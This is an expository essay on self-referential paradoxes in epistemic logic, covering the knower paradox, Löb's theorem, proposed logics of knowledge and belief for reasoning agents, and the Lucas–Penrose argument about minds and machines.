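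Jerzak gives a reason to doubt self-attributed accuracy when the agent's language is arithmetic, where sentences appear only as code numbers. If 587 is the code for "some number equals 0", the agent has to know that if it knows sentence number 587, then some number equals 0. It can't learn this just by thinking about what knowledge is, because it also has to decode 587. But decoding is mechanical, so this reason applies only to agents that might not finish it. It also doesn't apply in English, where anyone can see which sentence "you do not know this sentence" refers to.

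### Keeping G out of the language or out of the axioms

One remedy is to return to the operator K. S5 then satisfies both of Montague's assumptions and is consistent, but only because it has no sentence like G. If we add G ↔ ¬KG to S5 as an axiom, the same seven lines produce a contradiction. Bolander and Jerzak both cite work showing that operators become paradoxical once the language has other means of self-reference.

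The drawback is that the agent can no longer express "Sally knows everything that John knows" or "John did not know the first thing he said yesterday".

The alternative is to keep the predicate and restrict the sentences that the axioms cover. G is still in the language, but the axioms no longer include K⌜G⌝→G. In 1988 des Rivières and Levesque proved that accuracy, self-attributed accuracy, closure and knowledge of arithmetic are jointly consistent if they cover only "regular" sentences. In a regular sentence, K applies only to the name of a particular regular sentence, never to a variable. "I do not know that the striped block is on the white block" is regular, but "I know nothing about the striped block" is not. As Bolander observes, an operator could express every regular sentence, so this result does not cover the sentences that require a predicate.

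Morreau and Kraus extended the result in 1998 to some sentences that generalise over what an agent knows, such as "the system says only what it takes to be true". Bolander objects that their theorem, as stated, is almost trivial. The new sentences generalise over whatever satisfies a special predicate, but the axioms allow models in which nothing satisfies it. In such a model, any claim that everything satisfying the predicate has some property is true by default. He accepts that Morreau and Kraus did not intend this, and that the predicate is not empty in their own model.

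Bolander's own method is to draw a graph of which sentences depend on which. Each sentence is a point, and an arrow leads from it to

- φ, if the sentence is K⌜φ⌝;
- each of its immediate parts;
- each of its instances, if it is a generalisation.

Bolander defines a self-referential sentence as one that lies on a loop of arrows. The sentence "the robot knows that it does not know that the black block is on the dotted block" is not on a loop, because its path of arrows leads to "the black block is on the dotted block" and ends there. A knower sentence can take the form "the agent knows no sentence with property D", where only the knower sentence itself has property D. One of its instances is about the knower sentence, so a path of arrows leads from that sentence back to itself.

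He uses these graphs to find sets of sentences over which the axioms remain consistent. These sets are considerably larger than the regular ones but still exclude anything resembling the knower sentence. He thinks that nothing useful can come from reasoning about knower sentences, and so that an agent loses nothing if its axioms don't cover them.

Self-reference can be hard to spot. If a robot knows that it has no knowledge about a striped block, then that is itself knowledge about a striped block. Bolander solves this case by redefining "about". Some loops also cause no paradox. "This sentence is true" lies on a loop, but we can consistently call it either true or false. Banning every loop therefore excludes some harmless sentences, but a designer who allows some loops has to prove that they are safe.

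### Changing the logic

Jerzak blames the paradox on classical logic and keeps all three principles. He uses the logic K3, in which a sentence can have the value 1, 0 or ½. The value of ¬φ is 1 minus the value of φ, and the value of "φ and ψ" is the lower of the values of φ and ψ. An argument is valid if its conclusion has value 1 whenever all its premises do.

In a model with only one world, the agent knows exactly what is true there, so K⌜G⌝ has the same value as G. But G has the same value as ¬K⌜G⌝. If the value of G is *x*, then *x* = 1 − *x*, so *x* is ½.

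K3 blocks line 4 of Montague's proof. In classical logic, an assumption that leads to a contradiction is false, so its negation is true. In K3 the assumption may instead have the value ½, and then its negation also has the value ½ and we have not proved it.

But K3 is so weak that even "if φ then φ" is not always valid. With the usual conditional, it means "not φ, or φ", which has the value ½ if φ does. Accuracy is also a conditional, so it would fail too. Jerzak therefore uses a stronger conditional from Hartry Field, whose values are calculated in stages. After the first stage, "if φ then ψ" gets the value 1 if φ had no higher a value than ψ at the stage before, and 0 otherwise. The value of K⌜φ⌝ is the lowest value φ has at any world the agent considers possible. The actual world is one of these, so K⌜φ⌝ never has a higher value than φ. Accuracy therefore holds for every sentence, and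 Jerzak shows that self-attributed accuracy does too.

Closure still holds in a slightly weaker form, since the agent may use only inferences valid in the new logic. Ordinary mathematics is unaffected, because purely arithmetical sentences only have the values 0 and 1. But the agent can no longer argue by contradiction, or prove a conditional by assuming its first half, whenever a sentence about truth or knowledge might have the value ½. It can't always tell when this is the case. For example, "You do not know the first starred sentence on this page" is paradoxical only if it is itself the first starred sentence on the page.

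Jerzak finds his solution more convincing for English than for arithmetic. In his models, the agent knows every mathematical truth, so no machine could list what the agent knows. This makes the solution unattractive to anyone who wants to model a computer.

### Stating accuracy with the word "true"

In *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge*, Gorbow (2025) keeps classical logic and applies his axioms to every sentence. He rejects hierarchies of predicates K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on, like the one C. A. Anderson proposed in 1983, in which the axioms for each predicate cover only sentences built from lower ones. Gorbow finds such hierarchies hard to motivate, and he wants to use self-reference.

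His idea is to formalise accuracy more literally. The principle is that whatever an agent knows is *true*, but K⌜φ⌝→φ does not contain the word "true". Gorbow adds a predicate T, so that T⌜φ⌝ means that φ is true. His system KT (for "knowledge and truth") has the following main parts, which Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, sets out with his reasons for each:

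- Accuracy: for every agent and every sentence φ, if the agent knows φ, then φ is true.
- Closure: an agent that knows φ and φ→ψ also knows ψ.
- Necessitation: if KT proves φ, it also proves that every agent knows φ.
- Reflection: every agent knows whatever a smaller system called DCB proves. DCB contains arithmetic, closure and this reflection axiom itself, so the axiom is self-referential.
- Truth: ¬φ is true if and only if φ is not true, "φ and ψ" is true if and only if both parts are, and so on for the other ways of building sentences. KT also proves φ if and only if it proves T⌜φ⌝.

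The principles about truth come from a theory that Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard published in 1987. They do not include the rule that T⌜φ⌝ and φ are always equivalent, because that rule would make "this sentence is not true" lead to a contradiction, the liar paradox.

Montague's proof now stops at line 2. Accuracy gives K⌜G⌝→T⌜G⌝, but the next step needs T⌜G⌝→G. KT lets us infer G from T⌜G⌝ only once it has proved T⌜G⌝ outright, and here T⌜G⌝ depends on the assumption that the agent knows G. For ordinary sentences, including all sentences of pure arithmetic, KT proves that T⌜φ⌝ and φ are equivalent, so the original form of accuracy still holds for them. KT also proves, by necessitation, that the agent knows its accuracy axiom.

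### Why KT is consistent

Gorbow proves that KT is consistent by a method called revision semantics, which Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger invented for the liar paradox and Johannes Stern extended to necessity. It starts with a guess about which sentences are true and repeatedly corrects it. In a model with only one world, it works as follows:

1. Start with a list of sentences and count a sentence as true if it is on the list.
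2. Let the agent know exactly the sentences on the list.
3. Work out which sentences hold under this interpretation of "true" and "knows". They form the next list.
4. Repeat.

In a model with several worlds, each world has its own list of sentences, and the agent knows a sentence if it is on the list of every world the agent considers possible.

The sentence "0=0" is on every list after the first, but G keeps alternating between being on the list and off it. If G is not on a list, the agent does not know G, so G holds and goes on the next list. The agent then knows G, so G does not hold and is left off the list after that.

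At a stage where G is on the list, the agent knows G and G counts as true, but G does not hold, so K⌜G⌝→G fails. Gorbow's version, K⌜G⌝→T⌜G⌝, holds at every stage, because the agent always considers the actual world possible and so knows only sentences on that world's list.

The other axioms hold after enough revisions. If the first lists contain all the theorems of DCB, the reflection axiom holds at every stage. Each time a proof uses a rule such as "if KT proves φ, it also proves T⌜φ⌝", it needs one more revision, because a sentence has to hold at one stage to be on the list at the next. A proof uses the rules finitely many times, so every line of it holds from some stage onwards. A contradiction holds at no stage, so KT cannot prove one.

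No single stage satisfies all of KT, because a theorem by Vann McGee implies that the Friedman–Sheard theory is ω-inconsistent. For some property F, the theory proves that 0 has F, that 1 has F, and so on for each number, but it also proves that not every number has F. This doesn't produce a contradiction, because a proof can use only finitely many of these cases. But the theorems can't all be true if the only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on.

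KT contains this theory, so it has the same defect. Gorbow considers the defect harmless because each proof uses only a finite part of KT, and every finite part has a model with the ordinary numbers. This is a good defence for arithmetic, since it implies that KT never proves a false arithmetical sentence, but it is less satisfying for a theory of accurate agents. By necessitation, KT's agents know all of its theorems, and no interpretation of "true" and "knows" over the ordinary numbers makes them all hold. So although KT proves that whatever its agents know is true, we can't interpret that claim in the ordinary way for everything they know at once.

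### What KT cannot add, and what it gains

KT's necessitation rule cannot be turned into an axiom that agents know whatever KT proves. With that axiom, if KT proved a contradiction, the agents would know it, and by accuracy it would be true, which is impossible. KT would therefore prove its own consistency, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can do so.

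Positive introspection also needs rewording. If we add K⌜φ⌝→K⌜K⌜φ⌝⌝ for every φ, the paradox returns. An agent that knew G would know that it knows G, but by closure it would also know that it does not know G. It would then know a contradiction, so KT proves that the agent does not know G. This is equivalent to G, so by necessitation the agent also knows G.

Gorbow proves that a different version of positive introspection is consistent with KT. It says that if an agent knows that φ is true, then it knows that it knows φ. An agent can know φ without knowing that φ is true. Suppose *s* is a name for the sentence "0=0", but the agent doesn't know what *s* refers to. The agent knows that 0=0, so it knows the sentence that *s* names. But it does not know that *s* is true, so it does not know that it knows *s*. A matching version of negative introspection is also consistent with KT.

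KT can use self-reference to define common knowledge. A group has common knowledge of φ if every member knows φ and also knows that the group has common knowledge of φ. This definition refers to itself, and the diagonal lemma supplies a formula that satisfies it. For example, when a father makes an announcement to his children, each child hears it and knows that they are all in this situation. KT needs no special axioms for common knowledge, which is a good reason to think that self-reference can be useful as well as troublesome.

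### Giving up truth instead

All these proposals keep the principle that knowledge is true. For an agent with limited time and memory, a modeller may prefer to drop the principle and let "knowledge" mean whatever information the agent has accepted and acts on. Such agents do act on mistaken information, and both derivations of the paradox use the principle, so dropping it looks like an easy solution.

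It does block both derivations. But in the Kaplan–Montague version, accuracy first appears in line 3, so an agent that believes itself accurate still gets through lines 1 and 2. Write B for what the agent accepts, and let G now be equivalent to ¬B⌜G⌝:

1. B⌜B⌜G⌝→G⌝, by self-attributed accuracy.
2. B⌜G⌝, from line 1 by closure.
3. B⌜¬B⌜G⌝⌝, from line 2 by closure.

Since the agent believes G, G is false, so the agent's confidence in its own accuracy has led it to a false belief. By lines 2 and 3, it also believes the Moore sentence "G, and I do not believe G". A consistent agent with positive introspection cannot believe this, so the contradiction returns if the modeller also requires consistency and positive introspection. This is Richmond Thomason's result for belief.

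Dropping the axiom of self-attributed accuracy may not be enough either. Bolander proves that closure, consistency, knowledge of arithmetic, and positive and negative introspection are jointly inconsistent for a belief predicate, even with no assumption about accuracy. As in KD45, negative introspection and closure already make the agent believe that its beliefs are accurate. The modeller must therefore ensure that the agent does not believe B⌜G⌝→G, whether or not its beliefs are true.

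## Löb's theorem and reasoners who believe in their own accuracy

An agent that trusts itself about the knower sentence G ends up with a false belief. Löb's theorem shows that self-trust also has consequences for ordinary sentences. If an agent reasons well enough about itself and believes "if I believe φ, then φ is true", it also believes φ. For example, a forecaster might have no evidence about tomorrow's weather but be sure that if she ever believes it will rain tomorrow, it will. If she meets the theorem's conditions, she already believes it will rain.

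The theorem answers a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability, and a consistent theory cannot prove it. Henkin asked whether a theory can prove a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability. H is true if the theory proves it and false if it doesn't, so either answer seems possible. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that the theory always proves H. Because H is equivalent to Prov(⌜H⌝), the theory proves Prov(⌜H⌝)→H, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves H.

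The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* compares Löb's proof to Curry's paradox, in the form of a joke argument that Santa Claus exists. The argument uses a sentence S that means "Santa Claus exists if S is true". Suppose S is true. Then Santa Claus exists if S is true, and we have supposed that it is, so he exists. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus exists, which is what S means. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb replaced "true" with "provable", and the argument then needs the extra premise that if "Santa Claus exists" is provable, he exists.

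### The proof for a believer

Let φ be any sentence. The first half of the proof does not assume that the agent trusts itself.

1. S ↔ (BS→φ). The diagonal lemma supplies this self-referential sentence.
2. B(S→(BS→φ)), from line 1 by necessitation.
3. BS→(BBS→Bφ), from line 2 by closure, used twice.
4. BS→BBS, by positive introspection.
5. BS→Bφ, from lines 3 and 4.

So if the agent ever believes S, it also believes φ. Now suppose that it trusts itself about φ.

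6. B(Bφ→φ), by assumption.
7. B(BS→Bφ), from line 5 by necessitation.
8. B(BS→φ), from lines 6 and 7 by closure.
9. BS, from line 8 by closure, because the agent also believes line 1.
10. Bφ, from lines 5 and 9.

For the forecaster, S is "if I believe this sentence, it will rain tomorrow". She reasons that if she believed S, she would notice this and conclude that it will rain. She is sure that she would be right about rain, so she infers that if she believes S, it will rain. That is what S means, so she believes S, and therefore believes that it will rain.

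Line 7 requires the agent to know something about how it reasons. It must believe that its beliefs are closed and that it is introspective, as well as being so in fact. Smullyan's classification of reasoners in *Forever Undecided* separates these steps:

| Type | What the reasoner adds to the previous type |
|---|---|
| 1 | It believes every tautology, and if it believes φ and φ→ψ, it believes ψ |
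| 2 | It believes that its beliefs are closed in this way |
| 3 | Whenever it believes φ, it also believes Bφ |
| 4 | It believes Bφ→BBφ for every φ, so it knows about its own introspection |

Löb's theorem applies to type 4 reasoners who have S, the self-referential sentence. Smullyan does not define a type 5, because a type 4 reasoner already knows that it is of type 4.

### Belief in one's own consistency

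Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Let ⊥ be an obvious falsehood, such as "0 is not equal to 0". An agent with closed beliefs is consistent if it does not believe ⊥, so it believes in its own consistency if it believes ¬B⊥. Since ¬B⊥ is logically equivalent to B⊥→⊥, such an agent trusts itself about ⊥ and, by Löb's theorem, believes ⊥. If Peano arithmetic could prove its own consistency, it could therefore prove that 0 is not equal to 0.

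Gödel announced the second incompleteness theorem in 1931, long before Löb's proof, and outlined a different argument. A consistent theory never proves its Gödel sentence G. We can formalize the proof of this fact in Peano arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic proves that if it is consistent, it does not prove G. If it also proved that it is consistent, it would prove that it does not prove G. That statement is equivalent to G, so Peano arithmetic would prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

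A theory's proof of its own consistency would be little reason to trust it, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem did more damage to David Hilbert's programme, which aimed to prove in a weak, uncontroversial theory that the strong theories used in most of mathematics are consistent. A strong theory can prove whatever the weak one can, so it would then prove its own consistency, which the theorem rules out for consistent theories of this kind. Adding a theory's consistency as a new axiom does not solve the problem, because the enlarged theory, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency either.

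A consistent agent can be certain that it is inconsistent. One example is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic proves ⊥. If this axiom led to a contradiction, Peano arithmetic could prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the new theory is also consistent, although it proves that it is not. Smullyan remarks that a reasoner who believes he is inconsistent must have at least one false belief. If he is consistent, his belief that he is inconsistent is false, and if he is inconsistent, he believes everything, including false things.

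Smullyan also has a version without arithmetic, set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A native says to a visitor, "You will never believe that I'm a knight." The visitor is confident that he will never be "peculiar", Smullyan's word for someone who believes φ and also believes that he does not believe φ. He reasons that if he believed the native was a knight, he would believe what the native said, and so would be peculiar. Since he never will be, he will never believe that the native is a knight. But that is what the native said, so the visitor concludes that the native is a knight, and this belief makes him peculiar. If he is of type 3, he is also inconsistent, because he believes both that he believes the native is a knight and that he does not believe it.

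Smullyan calls this result a bit sad, because it seems so reasonable to believe that one is not peculiar. The visitor can avoid it by doubting the rules of the island. This is not possible for Peano arithmetic, because it proves that G is equivalent to G's unprovability.

Another modest-looking belief has the same effect. *Forever Undecided* calls a reasoner stable if it believes φ whenever it believes that it believes φ. Suppose a type 4 agent with self-referential sentences believes that it is stable, so that it believes BBφ→Bφ for every φ. Löb's theorem, applied to the sentence Bφ, then implies that the agent believes Bφ for every φ, including ⊥. Either the agent is stable and therefore believes every sentence, or its belief that it is stable is false.

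### An agent sure of its own accuracy believes everything

Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that, under certain assumptions, an agent that believes in its own full accuracy believes every sentence. *Languages with Self-Reference II* (Perlis 1988) lists Thomason's assumptions: the agent believes a suitable theory of arithmetic and every logically valid sentence, its beliefs are closed, it has positive introspection, and it believes Bφ→φ for every φ.

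Löb's theorem explains this result. The forecaster who trusts herself about rain believes that it will rain. If she also trusts herself about "it will not rain", she believes that too. Because her beliefs are closed under logical deduction, she then believes every other sentence.

Thomason's assumptions are weaker than those of Löb's theorem. His agent is introspective but need not know that it is, so line 7 may not be available. The knower sentence G is enough to derive a contradiction without it. The agent comes to believe both G and ¬BG, and by positive introspection it also believes BG, which contradicts ¬BG.

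Perlis blames such results on treating an agent's beliefs as fixed while the agent forms new beliefs about all of them. Suppose an agent has exactly two beliefs. If it comes to believe that it has exactly two, it has three, and the new belief is false, whereas the belief that it has at least two would have remained true. An agent's belief in its own accuracy is like the belief that it has exactly two beliefs. Peano arithmetic is sound, and it remains sound if we add the axioms "if Peano arithmetic proves φ, then φ" for every φ, because these axioms are about the original theory. The contradiction arises only if the axioms also cover the enlarged theory, including themselves.

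### Accurate, conceited and modest reasoners

Smullyan names different relations between an agent's beliefs and its opinion of them, and illustrates three of these with the example of a student and a theology professor. The professor tells the student that God exists if and only if the student will never believe that God exists. Suppose the professor is right and the student believes him.

An accurate reasoner has no false beliefs. If the student is accurate, he never believes that God exists, because if he did, God would not exist and his belief would be false. It then follows from the professor's statement that God does exist, though the student never believes it. Similarly, Peano arithmetic never proves Gödel's sentence, though the sentence is true.

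A conceited reasoner believes Bφ→φ for every φ, meaning he believes that all his beliefs are true. Suppose a conceited student believes a professor who tells him that God exists if and only if the student does not believe that God exists. The student reasons that if he believed in God, God would not exist, by the professor's statement, but God would also exist, because all his beliefs are true. He concludes that he does not believe in God. He then infers from the professor's statement that God exists, so he now believes in God. His belief that he does not believe in God is therefore false, and if the professor's statement is true, so is his belief in God. He would have avoided both errors if he had not assumed that all his beliefs are true.

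A modest reasoner believes Bφ→φ only when he already believes φ. Suppose the student believes that snow is white and has no opinion about whether God exists. He believes "if I believe that snow is white, then snow is white", but only because this follows trivially from his belief that snow is white. He does not believe "if I believe that God exists, then God exists", so he lacks a premise that the conceited student's argument needs.

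In his 1986 paper *Logicians Who Reason About Themselves*, Smullyan applied Löb's theorem to such reasoners. The theorem implies that every type 4 reasoner with the necessary self-referential sentences is modest. Such a reasoner trusts itself about φ if and only if it believes φ, so it cannot trust its judgement on a question it hasn't settled. For example, nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Unless Peano arithmetic proves the conjecture, it cannot prove the statement "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true".

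Modesty also does not protect an agent from error, since even an agent that believes everything counts as modest. A modest reasoner may have many false beliefs, and it trusts itself about each of them, because it believes Bφ→φ whenever it believes φ.

### Why Ahrenbach rejects the standard logics

Ahrenbach argues that Löb's theorem makes S4, S5 and KD45 unsuitable for agents that can understand self-referential sentences. All three logics include closure, necessitation and positive introspection, so they prove Löb's theorem for every φ once the sentence S is available.

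In S4 and S5, accuracy is an axiom. By necessitation the agent knows Kφ→φ for every φ, and by Löb's theorem it knows φ. Since known sentences are true, the logic proves every sentence. KD45 does not include accuracy, but it does include consistency, and this is enough:

1. ¬B⊥, by consistency.
2. B¬B⊥, from line 1 by necessitation.
3. B(B⊥→⊥), from line 2 by closure.
4. B⊥, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.
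5. Lines 1 and 4 contradict each other.

This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applied to an agent whose consistency is a law of the model. By necessitation, the agent believes this law, but a consistent agent of this kind cannot believe that it is consistent.

Without self-reference, all three logics are consistent. The simplest model has one world with an arrow to itself, where Bφ is true exactly when φ is, and all the axioms hold. If φ is ⊥, S would have to be equivalent to ¬BS, which in this model is equivalent to ¬S. No sentence in the language can be S, because each one is built from plain facts with "not", "if" and B, and is either true or false.

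Ahrenbach does not think leaving S out is acceptable. People understand sentences such as "if I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2", and he expects advanced artificial agents to understand them too. He also points out that game theorists already use self-reference when they define common knowledge.

The first reason is better than the second. Common knowledge refers to itself harmlessly, and S5 can accommodate it because it can be defined using possible worlds. A group has common knowledge of φ at a world if φ is true there and at every world reachable through any chain of the members' arrows. The sentence S is different because it refers to itself in the "if" part of a conditional, which acts like a negation.

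### Two systems without positive introspection

Ahrenbach's solution is to keep knowledge accurate and belief consistent, and to drop positive introspection for both. He gives two systems, Reasonable and Supported Löb-Safe Epistemic Doxastic logic, which differ only in the last axiom:

| Axiom | Formula |
|---|---|
| Closure | K(φ→ψ)→(Kφ→Kψ), and the same for B |
| Accuracy of knowledge | Kφ→φ |
| Consistency of belief | Bφ→¬B¬φ |
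| Knowledge implies belief | Kφ→Bφ |
| Reasonable Belief (first system) | Bφ→¬B¬Kφ |
| Supported Belief (second system) | Bφ→¬K¬Kφ |

Both systems have necessitation for knowledge. Because knowledge implies belief, the agent also believes every theorem.

Reasonable Belief means that if an agent believes φ, it does not believe that it fails to know φ, so it must know φ in at least one of the worlds it considers possible. Ahrenbach contrasts this with Overconfident Belief, Bφ→BKφ, under which the agent believes that all its beliefs are knowledge. Since knowledge implies belief, Overconfident Belief implies positive introspection, Bφ→BBφ. He also leaves out negative introspection for belief because it would bring positive introspection back.

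Supported Belief is weaker, requiring only that the agent does not *know* that it fails to know φ. Suppose a woman believes that her lottery ticket will lose but also believes that she does not know this, because she has only the odds to go on. This attitude seems sensible, but Reasonable Belief rules it out. Supported Belief permits it unless she knows that she lacks this knowledge, as she would if she knew that nobody can know the result before the draw.

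Ahrenbach calls a logic Löb safe if, for each operator, either one of the conditions of Löb's theorem fails or the logic lacks consistency. To show that his first system does not imply Löb's theorem for belief, he gives a model with two worlds, *w* and *v*. Arrows lead from *w* to *v* and from *v* to itself, and p is false at *v*. At *v* the agent does not believe p, so "if the agent believes p, then p" is true there. At *w* the agent considers only *v* possible, so it trusts itself about p. But it does not believe p at *w*, because p is false at *v*, and so Löb's theorem fails at *w*.

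The model is correct, but it shows only that the axioms do not imply Löb's theorem *in a language without self-referential sentences*. Its arrows are the same as in the earlier example of a KD45 agent that is wrong about the black block, and they meet every condition for KD45. The model therefore also refutes Löb's theorem for KD45, although Ahrenbach holds that KD45 fails. To find out whether the new systems are safe for the agents he has in mind, we have to add self-referential sentences.

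### What happens when the systems contain self-reference

Ahrenbach's two systems are inconsistent if their language contains the sentences that he says it should. He does not discuss this possibility, but it follows from Montague's theorem, which needs only accuracy, necessitation and a self-referential sentence. Dropping positive introspection does not help, because Montague's proof never uses it. Ahrenbach's own sentence S, with knowledge in place of belief, shows the problem for any φ:

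1. S ↔ (KS→φ), the self-referential sentence.
2. KS→S, by accuracy.
3. KS→φ. If KS is true, then S is true by line 2, so KS→φ is true by line 1, and φ follows.
4. S, from lines 1 and 3.
5. KS, from line 4 by necessitation.
6. φ, from lines 3 and 5.

This is the Santa Claus argument with "known" instead of "true". It proves every sentence without using Löb's theorem. If φ is ⊥, then S is the knower sentence.

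Perlis had already proved a general result of this kind. He showed that S5 becomes inconsistent when it is given a way to refer to its own sentences and substitute one expression for another, even with restrictions that are consistent in ordinary logic. An anonymous referee noticed that the proof does not use negative introspection, so it applies to every modal logic with closure, accuracy and necessitation, including Ahrenbach's logics of knowledge.

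One might reply that the language should allow self-reference only for belief. Ahrenbach's first example of a reflective sentence is indeed "the agent does not believe this sentence", which we can write as G ↔ ¬BG. But this is not safe either, because his last axiom connects belief to knowledge:

1. ¬KG. If the agent knew G, then G would be true and the agent would not believe it. But knowledge implies belief.
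2. K¬KG, from line 1 by necessitation.
3. ¬BG, from line 2, because Supported Belief does not let an agent believe what it knows it does not know.
4. G, from line 3.
5. KG, from line 4 by necessitation.
6. Lines 1 and 5 contradict each other.

Reasonable Belief implies Supported Belief, so the proof works in both systems. This argument, which is also not in Ahrenbach's paper, shows that the axiom meant to keep the agent's beliefs reasonable contributes to the problem.

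Dropping positive introspection does help if we consider belief alone. In Yamada's two-world example, the only arrows lead from each world to the other. If G is true at the first world and false at the second, there is no contradiction. At the first world the agent believes that G is false, so it does not believe G, and G is true. At the second it believes G, and G is false. Friedman and Sheard's theory of truth, which Gorbow uses in his solution to the knower paradox, gives a more general result. If we read "true" in that theory as "believed", the beliefs are closed and consistent and include every theorem, and the theory has all the self-referential sentences of arithmetic. So closure, consistency, necessitation and self-reference can coexist as long as positive introspection is absent.

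Nothing like this is possible for knowledge. Accuracy gives every world an arrow to itself, so Montague's contradiction returns.

Ahrenbach's systems are consistent if his language has no paradoxical sentences, but so are S4, S5 and KD45. If the language does have such sentences, his systems are inconsistent too. He can still defend dropping introspection on the ground that people often don't know what they know, but dropping it doesn't protect knowledge from self-referential paradoxes.

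Perlis instead suggests giving up necessitation for knowledge but keeping it for belief. He lets "believed" mean provable in a particular theory and defines knowledge as belief that is also true, using a truth predicate with restricted axioms. Knowledge is then accurate by definition, and the agent believes every theorem but does not necessarily know it. For example, the agent knows that the cat is either on the mat or not, but the theory does not prove that the agent knows that a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not believe this sentence" is either true or false. Perlis admits that the solution is static. Belief is defined as provability in one fixed theory, so the definition is out of date as soon as the agent learns something new.

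### Keeping introspection and giving up accuracy

Provability logic makes the opposite choice. Its standard system, GL (after Gödel and Löb), includes closure and necessitation and turns Löb's theorem into an axiom:

B(Bφ→φ)→Bφ

Positive introspection then follows. Accuracy and consistency are not axioms, and adding either one would make the logic inconsistent. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that if we read B as "the theory proves", for a theory such as Peano arithmetic, GL contains exactly the general laws of provability that its language can express.

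In the worlds picture, Löb's axiom requires that the arrows are transitive, as for positive introspection, and that no path of arrows goes on forever. No world can therefore have an arrow to itself, since a path could follow that arrow endlessly. Every path ends at a world with no arrows leaving it, where the agent believes every statement because it considers no world possible in which the statement is false. An agent that considers any world possible also considers one of these dead ends possible, so it can never rule out that it is inconsistent.

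Dead ends make self-reference harmless. Suppose the only arrow from *w* leads to a dead end *d*, and let G be equivalent to ¬BG. At *d* the agent believes everything, including G, so G is false. At *w* the agent considers only *d* possible, so it does not believe G, and G is true. We can always work backwards from the dead ends in this way to give each sentence one definite value at each world, but a loop has no dead end to start from.

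The self-referential sentences also have equivalents that don't refer to themselves. GL proves that G is equivalent to ¬B⊥, the claim that the agent is consistent. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* shows that if a sentence is equivalent to the provability of its own negation, it is also equivalent to the claim that the theory is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem can even help programs cooperate. Ahrenbach mentions work by Barasz and colleagues on programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's source code. In this game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Then if it is provable that both cooperate, each program can find a proof that the other will cooperate, so both do. The programs can prove this conditional,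 so by Löb's theorem they can prove that both cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Andrew Critch later found a version of the theorem for programs that can search only for proofs of limited length.

Ahrenbach regards GL as a logic for agents in the world of mathematics, and doubts that it suits humans who deal with their surroundings. He argues that giving up accuracy would conflict with the whole history of Western philosophy, and that giving up consistency would turn a theory of correct reasoning into a description of people with contradictory beliefs. The first objection is sound if B means knowledge, but most logics of belief have no accuracy axiom. The second confuses a law of the model with a fact about the agent. GL does not make agents inconsistent, since Peano arithmetic obeys GL and, as far as anyone knows, is consistent. GL does rule out making consistency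 a law, because necessitation would then make the agent believe in its own consistency.

A more serious problem is that a consistent GL agent can't believe, of any particular sentence φ, that it doesn't believe φ. Suppose it believes ¬Bφ. This implies Bφ→φ, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true, so the agent believes Bφ→φ too. By Löb's axiom it then believes φ, and by positive introspection it believes Bφ. Since it also believes ¬Bφ, it believes a contradiction, and therefore everything.

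Bolander's robot, which has to notice that it does not know where the striped block is, would therefore become inconsistent if it formed the belief "I do not believe that the striped block is on the floor", even though the belief had been true. The most it could safely believe is "if my beliefs are consistent, I do not believe that the striped block is on the floor". Similarly, Peano arithmetic proves that if it is consistent, it does not prove Gödel's sentence G. To act on this hedged belief, the robot would have to ask where the block is without first concluding that it doesn't know.

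## Machines that know their own program or their own truthfulness, but not both

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that no machine can match the human mind. Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, gives the basic form of the argument:

1. Suppose my mind is equivalent to a machine. A program can then print every mathematical sentence I accept, along with everything that follows from these sentences.
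2. The list includes Peano arithmetic, so by Gödel's theorem there is a true sentence G that is not on it.
3. I can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. I therefore accept G, so G is on the list after all.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. He concluded that consciousness must arise from quantum processes, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* recounts. Most philosophers and logicians are not fully convinced by either version, but according to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), they disagree about what is wrong with the argument.

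### The premise that we know we are sound

Line 3 is too strong. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the sentences on the list are consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove this conditional as well as I can. To conclude that G is true, I have to know that the list is consistent.

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) describes how I might infer that a formal system F is sound from knowing that my reasoning is sound and that F captures it. He finds it very implausible that I could know that F captures my reasoning. Such a system may be as complicated as my brain, and I can't discover by introspection which system it is. A brain scan might tell me, but that would be evidence from outside F, and there is no contradiction in using outside evidence to learn something that F cannot prove.

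Penrose thought that I could recognise F as sound just by examining it. He argued that I would see that its axioms are true and its rules valid, because I would never rely on rules I found dubious. Chalmers replies that a program simulating a whole brain doesn't consist of recognisable axioms and rules. An equivalent system of axioms and rules exists, but its rules may be as hard to understand as the brain itself.

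Gödel made a more careful claim than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture he claimed only that if someone knows with mathematical certainty that a system's axioms are correct, then the system does not contain everything she knows, because she also knows that it is consistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows how strong an assumption is needed to drop this condition. Suppose we add the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture, to the axioms of Peano arithmetic. The new system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. A mind that could tell whether any given system is consistent could therefore settle the Riemann hypothesis and every other question of the same logical form. No machine can do that, so anyone who assumes the mind can has already assumed Lucas's conclusion.

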